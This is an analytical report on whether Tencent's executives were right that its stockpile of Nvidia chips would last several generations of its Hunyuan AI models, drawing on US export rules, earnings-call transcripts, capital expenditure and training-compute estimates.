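# Tencent's claims to hold enough AI chips for several generations of its Hunyuan models

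## Background: Tencent, Hunyuan and the US limits on AI chips

In November 2023 Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, told analysts that it had enough chips to keep developing its AI model Hunyuan "for at least a couple more generations", as Deng reported in *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which the US government had barred from sale to China a few weeks earlier. Tencent had been the first company to order them, and Lau said its stock was among the largest in China. He did not define a generation, and Tencent appears never to have published a chip count, so judging the claim requires some knowledge of how the company uses its chips and what it could still buy.

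Tencent runs WeChat, a messaging and payments app with about 1.4 billion monthly accounts, and is one of the world's largest games companies. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* reports revenue of RMB 609 billion for that year. Games brought in about 30% of it, social networks (including music subscriptions and fees from mini games) 19%, and online advertising 17%. Another 33% came from a segment that combines payments, wealth management and cloud computing. The mix has changed only a little since then, with advertising at 21% by the third quarter of 2026, according to 腾讯控股's results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公佈* (2026). Tencent does not disclose cloud revenue in yuan, so outsiders cannot see how much it earns by selling time on its chips.

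Hunyuan is Tencent's family of large AI models, which the company launched in September 2023 and builds into its own products. By the end of that year it had reached the scale of a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. It used a "mixture of experts" design, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. The 2026 versions are named Hy3, Hy4 and so on. Tencent released a major version about every two months that year, with Hy4 on 4 November, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). At that pace, "a couple more generations" would last four months. If a generation means a jump in scale that takes several times as much computation, the phrase implies a much larger commitment.

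Four executives speak on Tencent's calls with analysts. Ma Huateng, who goes by Pony Ma, is chairman and chief executive and opens with a short statement. Lau and chief strategy officer James Mitchell review the business, and chief financial officer John Lo covers the accounts. These calls should be quoted with care because many of the quotations come from machine transcripts. In one transcript of the November 2025 call, Pony Ma appears as "Pauline Ma" and John Lo as "John Lau", whom a reader could easily mistake for Martin Lau.

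### Training, inference and three Nvidia chips

Training is the computation that builds a model. The model predicts what comes next in a batch of text, then the software measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This cycle repeats a great many times. A trillion-parameter model does not fit on one GPU (a processor that does many calculations in parallel), so engineers spread the parameters and the data over hundreds or thousands of GPUs. These must exchange partial results at every step before any of them can continue. One slow link can hold up the whole cluster, so training needs many fast chips with fast connections between them.

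Inference is the computation a finished model performs each time someone uses it. The model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters it needs from memory. With few users, the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. Hy4 flash, a cheaper model that Tencent released in November 2026, uses 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters for each token. At one byte per parameter, the chip has to read 12 gigabytes per token. If its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, it can generate at most about 330 tokens a second for one user, however fast it calculates.

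A chip that is slow at arithmetic can therefore still be good at this kind of inference. It also helps that operators can divide users' requests among separate groups of chips that don't need to exchange data with each other. Weaker chips are less suitable when they serve many users at once or process a long document, because arithmetic speed then becomes the limit again.

The table gives the specifications of Nvidia's H100 and two chips Nvidia derived from it for China. The figures are for the versions used in large servers, without the "sparsity" feature that doubles the advertised speed.

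| Chip | Computing speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed between chips (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 |

The H800 is close to an H100 with a slower link to other chips. The slower link makes training somewhat less efficient, but engineers can work around much of the problem, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s. The H20 has faster memory than either chip but only 15% of the H100's computing speed, so matching that speed takes nearly seven H20s. A stock of H800s is therefore much more useful for training than a stock of H20s, and Lau's 2023 claim was about H800s.

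### Four uses for the same chips

Hunyuan's developers have to share. Tencent's AI chips do four kinds of work:

- Advertising and recommendation, where models pick the ads and videos that each user sees. This was earning money before Hunyuan existed. Advertising revenue rose 23% in 2023, and Tencent gave part of the credit to upgrades of its advertising platform. For 2025 Tencent again credited AI with better ad targeting.
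- Training new versions of Hunyuan.
- Inference for Tencent's own products. The heaviest user is WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work, whose ten million or more daily users get through over 100 trillion tokens a day. When Hy4 arrived in WorkBuddy, so many people hit their usage limits on the first day that Tencent expanded capacity tenfold, IT168 reported.
- Rental to cloud customers, who pay either for GPUs or for access to models that run on them. Lau told analysts that GPU rental revenue grew by more than 30% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026).

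Management can move many chips from one use to another. In the third quarter of 2026 it gave more computing power to GPU rental and paid model access, which 腾讯控股 named as one reason cloud revenue grew faster. New purchases also have several uses. 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*, wrote that the large prepayments for computing power that quarter were for upgrades to the Hy models, inference for WorkBuddy, AI features across Tencent's products, and outside cloud customers.

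Whether Tencent has enough chips for Hunyuan therefore depends on the size of its stock and on how much it is willing to take away from advertising and paying customers. A company that turned away every cloud customer could call a modest stock sufficient. By November 2025, executives had narrowed their claim to having enough chips for internal use, which excludes the rental business.

### The rules, October 2022 to November 2026

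The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, grades chips mainly by "total processing performance", or TPP. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 and the H800 both score about 15,800 (989 × 16), and the H20 scores about 2,370.

- **7 October 2022.** BIS required a licence to sell China any chip that both scored 4,800 or more and had a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the link to 400 and sold the result as the H800.
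- **17 October 2023.** BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under control. Six days later the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied at once. China and the other affected markets had supplied about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the company was already preparing chips that would stay within the new limits, as King reported in *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China* (2023). The H20 was one of them. A companion rule, effective 17 November, covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That bears on Tencent indirectly, since it had said it would look for Chinese-made alternatives.
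- **9 April 2025.** The US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence as well. This time the criteria were memory bandwidth and link speed, so the controls had reached a chip whose main strength was inference.
- **13 May 2025.** BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. On the same day it issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere risked breaking US rules. It also warned that supplying computing power to train models for Chinese companies could require a licence where the supplier knew of a military-intelligence or weapons use. Tencent held its first-quarter call the next day.
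- **July to September 2025.** Nvidia said in July that Washington had promised to license H20 sales again. Beijing then pushed the other way. The Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, officials discouraged companies from buying it, and by September the pressure extended to another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D.
- **15 January 2026.** The US opened the door to a much stronger chip, the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. Among the conditions, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive, and an independent US laboratory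 has to test the chips before export. The change applies only to sales into China and Macau. For Chinese companies' sites elsewhere, BIS kept the presumption of denial.
- **31 May 2026.** BIS issued guidance on those foreign sites. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips wherever it is, and has done since November 2023, the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained. The retreat of May 2025 had not changed that.
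- **19 November 2026.** A rule on data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies took effect.

US permission was not enough for Tencent to obtain the H200, because Beijing had the final say on imports, as a Reuters dispatch on LexisNexis noted in January 2026. Later that month, HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* relayed a Reuters report that China had approved about 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together. But in mid-May, according to Quartz (2026), Beijing's hesitation had stalled every transaction, even though Washington had cleared Tencent and other buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the first deliveries came in the summer, with roughly 10,000 chips each for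 Tencent and ByteDance. Tencent's delivery was under a seventh of what the US licence terms allowed it.

Chinese companies could also rent computing power, which US rules largely allowed for most of this period. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the export regulations do not cover offering computing capacity over a network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap in the rules to those opinions. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to receive advanced Nvidia chips at its own data centre in Malaysia, for example, but could rent the same chips at another company's data centre there.

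The November 2026 rule narrows that gap. BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million TPP, at one site or across linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, a small training cluster. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

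The rule's stated purpose is to hinder these companies from using US chips "to train advanced SI models", as quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

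These measures left Tencent with the chips it already had in China. Each new restriction made that stock more valuable to the company and gave analysts a reason to ask about it again.

### What an earnings call is

Those questions come up on earnings calls, the quarterly sessions at which executives of a listed company present results and take questions from analysts trying to value its shares. Executives can expect the share price to fall if they admit to a chip shortage, but they risk trouble with regulators if they mislead investors. They therefore have reason to give answers that are reassuring, defensible and short on numbers.

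Tencent's accounts get more scrutiny than remarks made on its earnings calls. Auditors examined its full-year results for 2023. Quarterly results do not go through a full audit. Tencent (2025) labelled its results for the third quarter of 2025 unaudited, and a year later 腾讯控股 used the same label but noted that the auditor had carried out a review, which is a lighter check. Neither an audit nor a review covers Lau's replies to analysts. A remark that chips will last for two more generations is also a forecast, and it depends on training plans and chip allocations that outsiders cannot see and that Tencent can change before the next call.

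## What the executives said, call by call

### November 2023: the early H800 order

On 15 November 2023, four weeks after the US government had barred the H800, UBS analyst Kenneth Fong asked how the chip ban would affect Tencent's AI strategy, including product launches and ways of making money. Lau spent most of his answer on what Hunyuan could already do, such as summarising meetings and writing code, and came to the chips last. He said Tencent had ordered the H800 before anyone else and so had enough for "at least a couple more generations" of Hunyuan. He added that the ban did not really affect the model's development "in the near future". Alpha Spread's *Revenue Up, Profits Surge Amid New Game Successes* (2023) contains the whole exchange.

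Earlier in the same answer, Lau had said that Tencent was preparing "the next generation of our Hunyuan model", which would use the mixture-of-experts design. Tencent had that design working by the end of the year. If he meant the same thing by "generation" both times, a generation could arrive within weeks, and "a couple more" may have included the model his engineers were already building, leaving only one after it. He may equally have started counting after that model.

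Lau also conceded that the ban would hurt Tencent's ability to rent out its chips through its cloud service. He said engineers would have to get more work out of each chip. Tencent would try to keep most of its high-performance chips for training by moving inference onto lower-performance ones, and it would look for a Chinese source of training chips. So he was claiming that the stock would last Hunyuan for a limited time, and that Tencent would need to find an alternative before it ran out.

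On the same call, John Choi of the brokerage Daiwa asked about capital expenditure in 2024. John Lo said it would take a similar share of revenue to 2023, plus about one percentage point "if we are able to get more GPUs". So Tencent wanted more chips and had the money for them. Alicia Yap of Citi asked about an AI assistant for consumers, and Lau said the idea was still at an "early stage of concept design". Tencent had no mass-market chatbot to run in 2023, which made it much easier to reserve the best chips for training.

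### 2024: efficiency gains, but no claim about chips

Lau did not repeat the claim when analysts questioned him in March 2024. Nobody asked about chip supply on the November 2024 call, and no executive raised it, according to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Q3-2024 Analysis* (2024). On that call, a month before DeepSeek released V3, Tencent was already reporting efficiency gains of its own. It said Hunyuan Turbo, a new version of the model, had doubled the efficiency of training and inference compared with its predecessor, Hunyuan Pro, but its executives drew no conclusion about how long the chips would last.

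Choi asked how much AI would contribute to cloud revenue, and management replied that Tencent earned less from AI than US cloud companies did because demand in China was weaker. They said few large enterprises were buying computing power to experiment with AI, the market for subscription business software was less active, and there were fewer AI start-ups. Six months later, the executives attributed slow cloud growth to a shortage of GPUs instead.

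### March and May 2025: smaller training clusters

The executives first cited DeepSeek on 19 March 2025, when Mitchell told analysts that its results had ended the belief that each new generation of models needs roughly ten times as many GPUs.

Training does not use chips up. A cluster that has trained one model can start on the next the following day, so a stock runs out only when new models outgrow it or the chips age and fail. If a cluster takes one month to train today's model and every generation needs ten times as much computation, the same cluster will need ten months for the next model and more than eight years for the one after that. If the requirement stays flat, it can train a model a month for as long as the hardware works. How many generations a stock lasts therefore depends mostly on that growth rate, and Mitchell was saying that people had set it far too high.

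On the same call, Lau described rush orders for chips to meet demand for inference and demand from cloud customers, while Tencent was arguing that training needed fewer chips than people had supposed.

Fong returned to the subject on 14 May 2025, after the US had imposed a licence requirement on the H20, and asked how this would affect spending, AI development and product launches. Lau said the situation was "very dynamic" and that new US guidance had come out overnight. He then said Tencent had a "pretty strong stockpile" from earlier purchases and explained how the company would use it, according to the transcript in Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

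Tencent would first use its chips for advertising and content recommendation, which earn money immediately. Training large language models was "the next priority". In 2023 Lau had talked of keeping most of the high-performance chips for training, but training now came second, at least for the stockpile as a whole. Advertising models may run well enough on weaker chips, which would make the two plans compatible, but Lau did not say how he would divide the stock by type of chip.

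He argued that enough chips would remain for training because Tencent could now get very good results from a smaller cluster. Over the past few months, he said, the company had moved away from what American tech companies call the scaling law, which he described as requiring them to keep expanding the training cluster. (Researchers use the term for the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computation, data and parameters.) He said post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, also offered a lot of room for improvement and did not necessarily need a very large cluster. He concluded that Tencent "should have enough high-end chips" to continue training for "a few more generations going forward".

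Lau's argument supports the claim that Tencent could keep training new versions of Hunyuan, but it gives much less reason to think those versions would keep up with the best models. Competitors can also use methods that get more out of each chip, and a competitor with more chips can use them to train a better model.

It is also unclear which chips Lau meant by "high-end chips" in May 2025. In 2023 he had named the H800, but this time he was answering a question about "high-end GPU" licensing, and the chip that had just come under licence was the much slower H20. His remark that training "requires higher-end chips" suggests he meant H800s, but he could have been describing a stock made up largely of H20s.

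Lau located the bigger problem in inference. Models that reason step by step produce many more tokens to answer a hard question, and agents, which carry out tasks in several stages, produce more again. He offered three remedies:

- **Better software.** If engineers double the efficiency of inference, he said, that is equivalent to doubling the number of GPUs. He thought there was still "quite a bit of room" for such gains.
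- **Smaller models.** Many applications do not need the largest model. Tencent could build models of different sizes for different jobs, partly by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.
- **Other chips.** Tencent could use whatever it could legally import or buy in China, including ASICs, which are chips designed for a narrow range of tasks. Lau mentioned these mainly for running smaller models.

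The remedies are plausible, and Tencent had already named two of them, efficiency and weaker chips, in 2023. But Lau gave no figures for the demand or the savings, so an analyst could not tell from the answer which was growing faster.

Elsewhere on the May call, the executives gave conflicting accounts of whether Tencent was short of GPUs. Mitchell said that limited GPU availability was holding back AI revenue in the cloud, and the executives described GPU rental as a "lower priority" when chips were scarce. But when an analyst from Macquarie asked how Tencent would balance investment against revenue, an executive replied that it would go "full speed" in building demand for its AI products. The executive said that having more demand than the GPUs could handle would be "a nice problem to have", but that Tencent was not there yet. The two accounts would be consistent if Tencent was keeping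 its own products supplied by leaving cloud customers short.

### August and November 2025: present needs

By 13 August 2025, the US had promised to license the H20 again and Chinese officials were raising doubts about its security. In Tencent's *TCEHY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), William Packer of the bank BNP asked where the company would get its chips. Lau said he had no "definitive answer on the import situation yet" because the two governments were still talking. He said Tencent nevertheless had enough chips for training and for the "continuous upgrade of our existing models", and "many options" for inference. When Ellie Jiang of Macquarie asked about supply later in the call, Lau gave essentially the same answer.

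Lau no longer spoke of generations. The phrase "existing models" commits a speaker to much less about the future than "a few more generations" does, though the difference may not mean much, because an upgrade to an existing model can be large and Tencent might well give the result a new version number. Lau also gave no reason this time why the chips would suffice for training. The efficiency gains he cited in his answers about chips were all for inference. He did tell Ronald Keung of Goldman Sachs that Tencent was working on more efficient training too, but he presented this as one of several ways to improve Hunyuan and did not connect it with chip supply.

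Robin Zhu of the research firm Bernstein asked why Tencent did not put far more capital into its AI products, and Lau answered that it had to be "spending smartly" rather than going all in on chips, staff and marketing. The company had not changed its capital expenditure target for that year. Mitchell told Yap that Tencent was rebuilding cloud growth "without depending too much on the vagaries of the GPU supply situation". It would rent out more GPUs if it had them, but it was also selling ordinary processors, storage and databases.

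Three months later, on 13 November 2025, an analyst asked whether Tencent was investing too timidly in AI and might lose ground to competitors. Sun reports in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage* that Lau said the company had enough GPUs for internal use and that Hunyuan and the team behind it were improving. Lau was more direct this time about the shortage's effect on cloud revenue, which he said would have been growing faster without it. "When AI chips are in short supply, we prioritize internal use," he said.

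Lau's answer in November is consistent with what Mitchell said in August, since a cloud business can grow without more GPUs and still grow faster with them. But it shows that Tencent was giving up some cloud growth. Executives also said that capital expenditure for 2025 would be below their earlier guidance but above the 2024 figure, according to Wallstreetcn (2025). Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Minutes)* (2025) attributes that quarter's fall in operating capital expenditure mainly to "changes in the supply chain". If so, at least part of the restraint the analyst had asked about was involuntary.

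### Garbled words and misplaced names

Errors in the machine transcripts sometimes change the meaning. In Alpha Spread's version of the November 2023 call, Fong asks about the "U.S. take spend", and Lau says that "the shipment" affects Tencent's ability to resell chips and that Tencent will look for "domestic stores", which could suggest a late delivery. A second transcript, Tencent (2023), has "chip band" and "domestic source", but renders Hunyuan as "when you". *Tencent Says It Has Enough Chips to Develop AI Model* (Li, 2023), a journalist's report, confirms that the correct wording is "chip ban" and "domestic source". All three sources include the phrase "at least a couple more generations".

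The transcripts also differ on numbers. On the same call, Mitchell compared Tencent's advertising margin with that of its closest global counterpart, which appears as 18% in one transcript and 80% in the other.

The speaker names are even less reliable. In the second 2023 transcript, Mitchell's answer about games appears under Lau's name, so Lau seems to hand the next question to himself. Several other answers from management appear under the names of the analysts who asked the questions. The May 2025 transcript attributes many answers to Pony Ma, who normally speaks only at the start. These include the remarks about GPU rental and "a nice problem to have", which are more likely Lau's. The answer on the stockpile appears under Lau's name, which fits because he also took Fong's chip question in 2023. The wording of that answer probably contains at least one error, because "force buying GPUs"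 makes more sense as "brute-force buying".

The main claims about the later calls are well supported. Li (2025), in *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*, quotes Lau's August sentence about training and upgrades in the same words as the transcript. The transcript page is dated 15 August, but Li places the call on Wednesday, which was the 13th. Wallstreetcn and Morningstar both confirm that, in November 2025, management said it had enough chips for internal use. The speaker, Martin Lau, appears as Liu Chiping in Wallstreetcn and as Chi Ping Lau in some transcripts.

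### How the claim changed

Lau's "a few more generations" in May 2025 referred to a different stock of chips from his "a couple" in 2023, because Tencent had kept buying GPUs in the meantime. He was also working with a lower estimate of what each generation would need. The May 2025 claim therefore cannot show whether the H800s Tencent held in 2023 would have been enough on their own.

Lau's reasons also changed. In 2023 he said Tencent had enough chips because it had bought early. By May 2025 he still pointed to earlier purchases, but his argument that the chips would last depended on using smaller clusters.

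By November, Lau's claim covered more kinds of work than before, but he no longer said how long the chips would last. In May and August 2025, he had claimed to have enough chips only for training and spoke of remedies or options for inference. The November claim, of enough chips for "internal use", also covers inference for Tencent's own products and the advertising models. None of the claims covered cloud customers, since Lau had conceded in 2023 that the ban would hurt resale.

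| Date | Wording | Type of chip | Scope | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | "at least a couple more generations" | H800 | Future development of Hunyuan | Tencent ordered first and held a large inventory |
| 14 May 2025 | "a few more generations going forward" | "High-end chips", no model named | Future training | Earlier purchases; smaller clusters and post-training |
| 13 August 2025 | "enough chips for training and continuous upgrade of our existing models" | Not named | Training and upgrades of current models | None given for training |
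| 13 November 2025 | Sufficient for internal use (as reported) | GPUs, no model named | Tencent's own current needs, excluding rental | Internal use comes before rental when chips are short |

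## What Tencent's spending and models show

Lau never quantified his claims. But Tencent publishes its capital expenditure every quarter, and its engineers have published enough about a few Hunyuan models for outsiders to estimate the computation used to train them.

### Capital expenditure and the missing chip count

Tencent's total capital expenditure by quarter, in billions of yuan:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
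|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 14.4 | 8.7 | 17.1 | 36.6 |
| 2025 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 13.0 | over 17 |
| 2026 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 81.4 | – |

The entry for the end of 2025 is a minimum. Executives said in November 2025 that spending for the year would exceed 2024's, which required Tencent to spend another 17 billion yuan.

When Lau first made his claim, Tencent was spending about 8 billion yuan a quarter in total, a tenth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026. Whatever the H800 order cost, Tencent has almost certainly spent far more on later purchases.

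Nobody can work out a number of chips from these sums. Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) defines capital expenditure to also include software, data centres, land use rights, offices and intellectual property, and there is no breakdown. The amount Tencent pays in a quarter also differs from the capital expenditure it records. In the second quarter of 2026, it recorded 52.8 billion yuan and paid 59.3 billion. In the third, it recorded 81.4 billion and paid 65.1 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

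Only outside estimates exist of how many chips Tencent has. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tencent bought roughly 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, H800 and H20, in 2024. Microsoft, the largest buyer, bought 485,000, according to Fortune (2024). Omdia's figure includes the H20, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cloud giants bought more of Nvidia's flagship AI chips*. The US had barred the H800 before 2024 began, so H20s probably made up nearly all of Tencent's total. In arithmetic speed, 230,000 H20s equal about 34,000 H100s. That is a large fleet for inference but a much less impressive one for training. Tencent bought these chips after Lau's first claim, so they are relevant only to the later ones.

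### Why spending fell in 2025

Tencent's quarterly capital expenditure fell by almost two thirds between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Executives had forecast that it would be in the "low teens" as a percentage of 2025 revenue, but it was 10.7% over the first nine months and 6.7% in the third quarter alone. They attributed the lower spending mainly to supply, according to Dolphin Research's minutes.

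Tencent may also have chosen to limit its spending. Lau had talked in August of "spending smartly", and Tencent believed it could train on smaller clusters. It had also bought heavily in the two quarters before H20 sales required a licence, so it may have needed less for a while.

Chip supply explains the timing better. Spending fell after Washington restricted the H20 in April, and fell again over the summer as Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. Tencent also had cloud customers it could not serve, so it had good reason to buy more chips if it could get them.

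Tencent's spending rebounded to 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, which complicates this a little. Its first H200s arrived only that summer, after the spending, so it must have found other things to buy. Either Chinese chips had become good and plentiful enough, or Tencent was now willing to pay for equipment it had passed over in 2025. Mitchell's remarks in November 2026 about progress on Chinese chips support the first explanation.

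A shortage in 2025 would not refute the claim that Tencent had enough chips for its own use, because the chips it failed to buy could all have been meant for renting out.

### What a generation costs to train

Hunyuan-Large, a model from November 2024, is a good worked example because Tencent published the two most important numbers. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) reports that the model uses 52 billion of its 389 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 7 trillion tokens.

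A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token. Two of them (a multiplication and an addition) produce the prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. That gives

6 × (52 × 10⁹) × (7 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H800 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, the job takes about 1.5 million chip-hours, or six to seven days on 10,000 chips, a number chosen only for illustration.

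The rule of thumb probably underestimates the computation needed here. *Hunyuan-Large* applies it only to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model trained on long sequences, the paper replaces the rule's factor of six with 9.59 and adds a small extra term. This raises the total to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take ten days on the same cluster.

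| Computation needed | Time by the rule of thumb | Time by the paper's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Hunyuan-Large | 6 days | 10 days |
| 10 times as much | 2 months | 3 months |
| 100 times as much | 21 months | 33 months |

If each generation needs ten times the computation of the one before, 10,000 H800s would be comfortably enough to train the first successor to Hunyuan-Large. Training the second would take so long that the model might be out of date before it was finished. If the increases were smaller, the same chips would be enough for many versions. On 10,000 H20s, even training Hunyuan-Large again would take six to ten weeks.

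These times cover only one successful run. The small trial models that the team trained to choose Hunyuan-Large's size used very little compute. The largest would have needed about 0.03% as much as the main run. But developers also run larger experiments, and some runs fail. Nearly 1.5 trillion of the training tokens were synthetic, so other models had to generate them first. Post-training takes additional compute, and Tencent's advertising business and other products need chips at the same time.

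A footnote in the same paper offers a clue to what Lau may have meant by a generation. Tencent began training its first trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in November 2023, the month of his claim, and its flagship model had that design by February 2024, so going from the start of training to use took about three months. If Lau was counting this model, Tencent had delivered one of the "couple" of generations by spring 2024.

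### Did smaller clusters really suffice?

The efficiency argument of 2025 was that new models no longer needed ten times as many GPUs. The next large model with published figures supports this. The paper *Hunyuan-TurboS* (May 2025) describes a model with 56 billion active parameters, trained on 16 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training it took about 2.5 times as much computation as training Hunyuan-Large, and would take 16 days on the illustrative cluster.

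That is far below tenfold, but the two papers are only six months apart. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but growth at that pace would multiply the requirement by about six each year, and a fixed stock of chips could not meet it for long.

Later models don't need more compute per token than Hunyuan-Large, since they have fewer active parameters (21 billion in Hy3 and 49 billion in the Hy4 preview). Tencent gave no token count when it announced the Hy4 preview, saying only that the volume of data had grown significantly. The model's initial training would have needed about 74 trillion tokens, more than four times what TurboS used, to take ten times as much compute as Hunyuan-Large's. Post-training could have added a lot of compute, though, and there is no public figure for it.

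Tencent's engineers have also reported a way to train models faster on the same chips. Newer models handle long documents with sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a small selection of earlier ones. In *HyScale*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that selecting those tokens had become the bottleneck, taking 47% of a training step's working time for sequences of a million tokens. Their system avoids storing a score for every earlier token and reuses its first selection, whereas existing software repeats the search. On 512 H20s, it trained GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, 2.07 times as fast as the standard software. The system is already in production use.

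How much this saves overall depends on how much of the training uses long sequences. Tencent trained TurboS mostly on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The stages that extended it to long documents used 50 billion tokens out of 16 trillion, about 0.3%, so doubling the speed of those stages would have saved almost nothing. Hy4 accepts more than a million tokens and does long tasks as an agent, so it may well benefit more.

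*HyScale* is also rare public evidence of which chips Hunyuan's engineers use. Besides the 512 H20s, the team ran tests on 32 H800s, three years after the US had barred them. The paper does not show how many of either chip Tencent owns, but it makes it more plausible that the "high-end chips" Lau had in mind for training in May 2025 included H20s.

### The models since November 2023

Tencent's main text models since the first claim are these:

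| Date | Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (in use) | Trillion-parameter flagship | about 1,000 | – |
| 2024 | Hunyuan Turbo | – | – |
| November 2024 | Hunyuan-Large | 389 | 52 |
| 2025 | Hunyuan-TurboS | 560 | 56 |
| June 2025 | Hunyuan-A13B | 80 | 13 |
| December 2025 | HY2 | about 400 | – |
| April 2026 | Hy3 preview | 295 | 21 |
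| July 2026 | Hy3 | 295 | 21 |
| August 2026 | Hy4 preview | 770 | 49 |
| November 2026 | Hy4 | – | – |
| November 2026 | Hy4 flash | 224 | 12 |

Some of these models are closely related. The July version of Hy3 is the April preview with more post-training. A13B is a small model, as the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) shows. Even so, by any ordinary count of versions, Tencent produced more than the couple of generations it had said its chips would cover. It was right in the narrow claim that development could continue.

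Hunyuan TurboS ranked among the top seven models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. By April 2026, however, Tencent was trying to catch up with competitors. Hy3 preview replaced a DeepSeek model in Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, according to Caixin Global (2026). Tencent had enough chips to serve users while Yuanbao relied on DeepSeek's model, but its own model was presumably not good enough. Yuanbao had 57 million monthly users, compared with 345 million for ByteDance's Doubao.

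Chow observed in *Tencent releases Hy3-preview* that Hy3 preview was smaller than HY2 and went against a trend towards models with trillions of parameters. Tencent's *Hy3 preview* describes it as the strongest model the company had shipped. It was also the first under a new chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, and the first since Tencent began rebuilding its training infrastructure in February 2026. If new people and software could produce a better and smaller model within a few months, at least part of the gap had little to do with the number of GPUs.

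Hy4 has brought Tencent close to the best Chinese models whose weights (parameters) anyone can download. In a blind comparison by 163 experts on 203 engineering tasks, the Hy4 preview scored 2.99 out of 4, against 2.94 for Kimi K3 and 2.92 for GLM-5.3. Tencent reported that the November version scored 3.04 on financial tasks, ahead of a smaller DeepSeek model at 2.97 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.68. However, Tencent ran the first test, its finance division helped with the second, and Hy4's leads over the closest competitor were small. Some outside support comes from the Agent Arena leaderboard, where Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on 6 November, according to 腾讯控股.

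Tencent pointed out that Hy3 had been among the top three models by token consumption on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. That ranking is harder to interpret because Hy3 was free on OpenRouter until 21 July (Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*). In its August results, Tencent also called Hy3 a stepping stone towards state-of-the-art models "in the future", conceding that it was not yet state of the art.

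### Rented chips

These Hunyuan releases are weak evidence about the 2023 stockpile because Tencent bought more chips afterward. Tencent has also reportedly rented Nvidia chips in Japan. If so, some Hunyuan versions may have relied little on chips it owned, which would make the releases even weaker evidence.

Tencent prepaid about 51 billion yuan for computing power in the second quarter of 2026. Its free cash flow was minus 13.8 billion yuan, but would have been plus 37.6 billion without those prepayments. Tencent counted them in operating cash flow, where companies usually record payments for services, while equipment purchases usually go under investment. It is therefore reasonable to guess that Tencent was renting capacity, though it did not say what the contracts covered or where the chips were.

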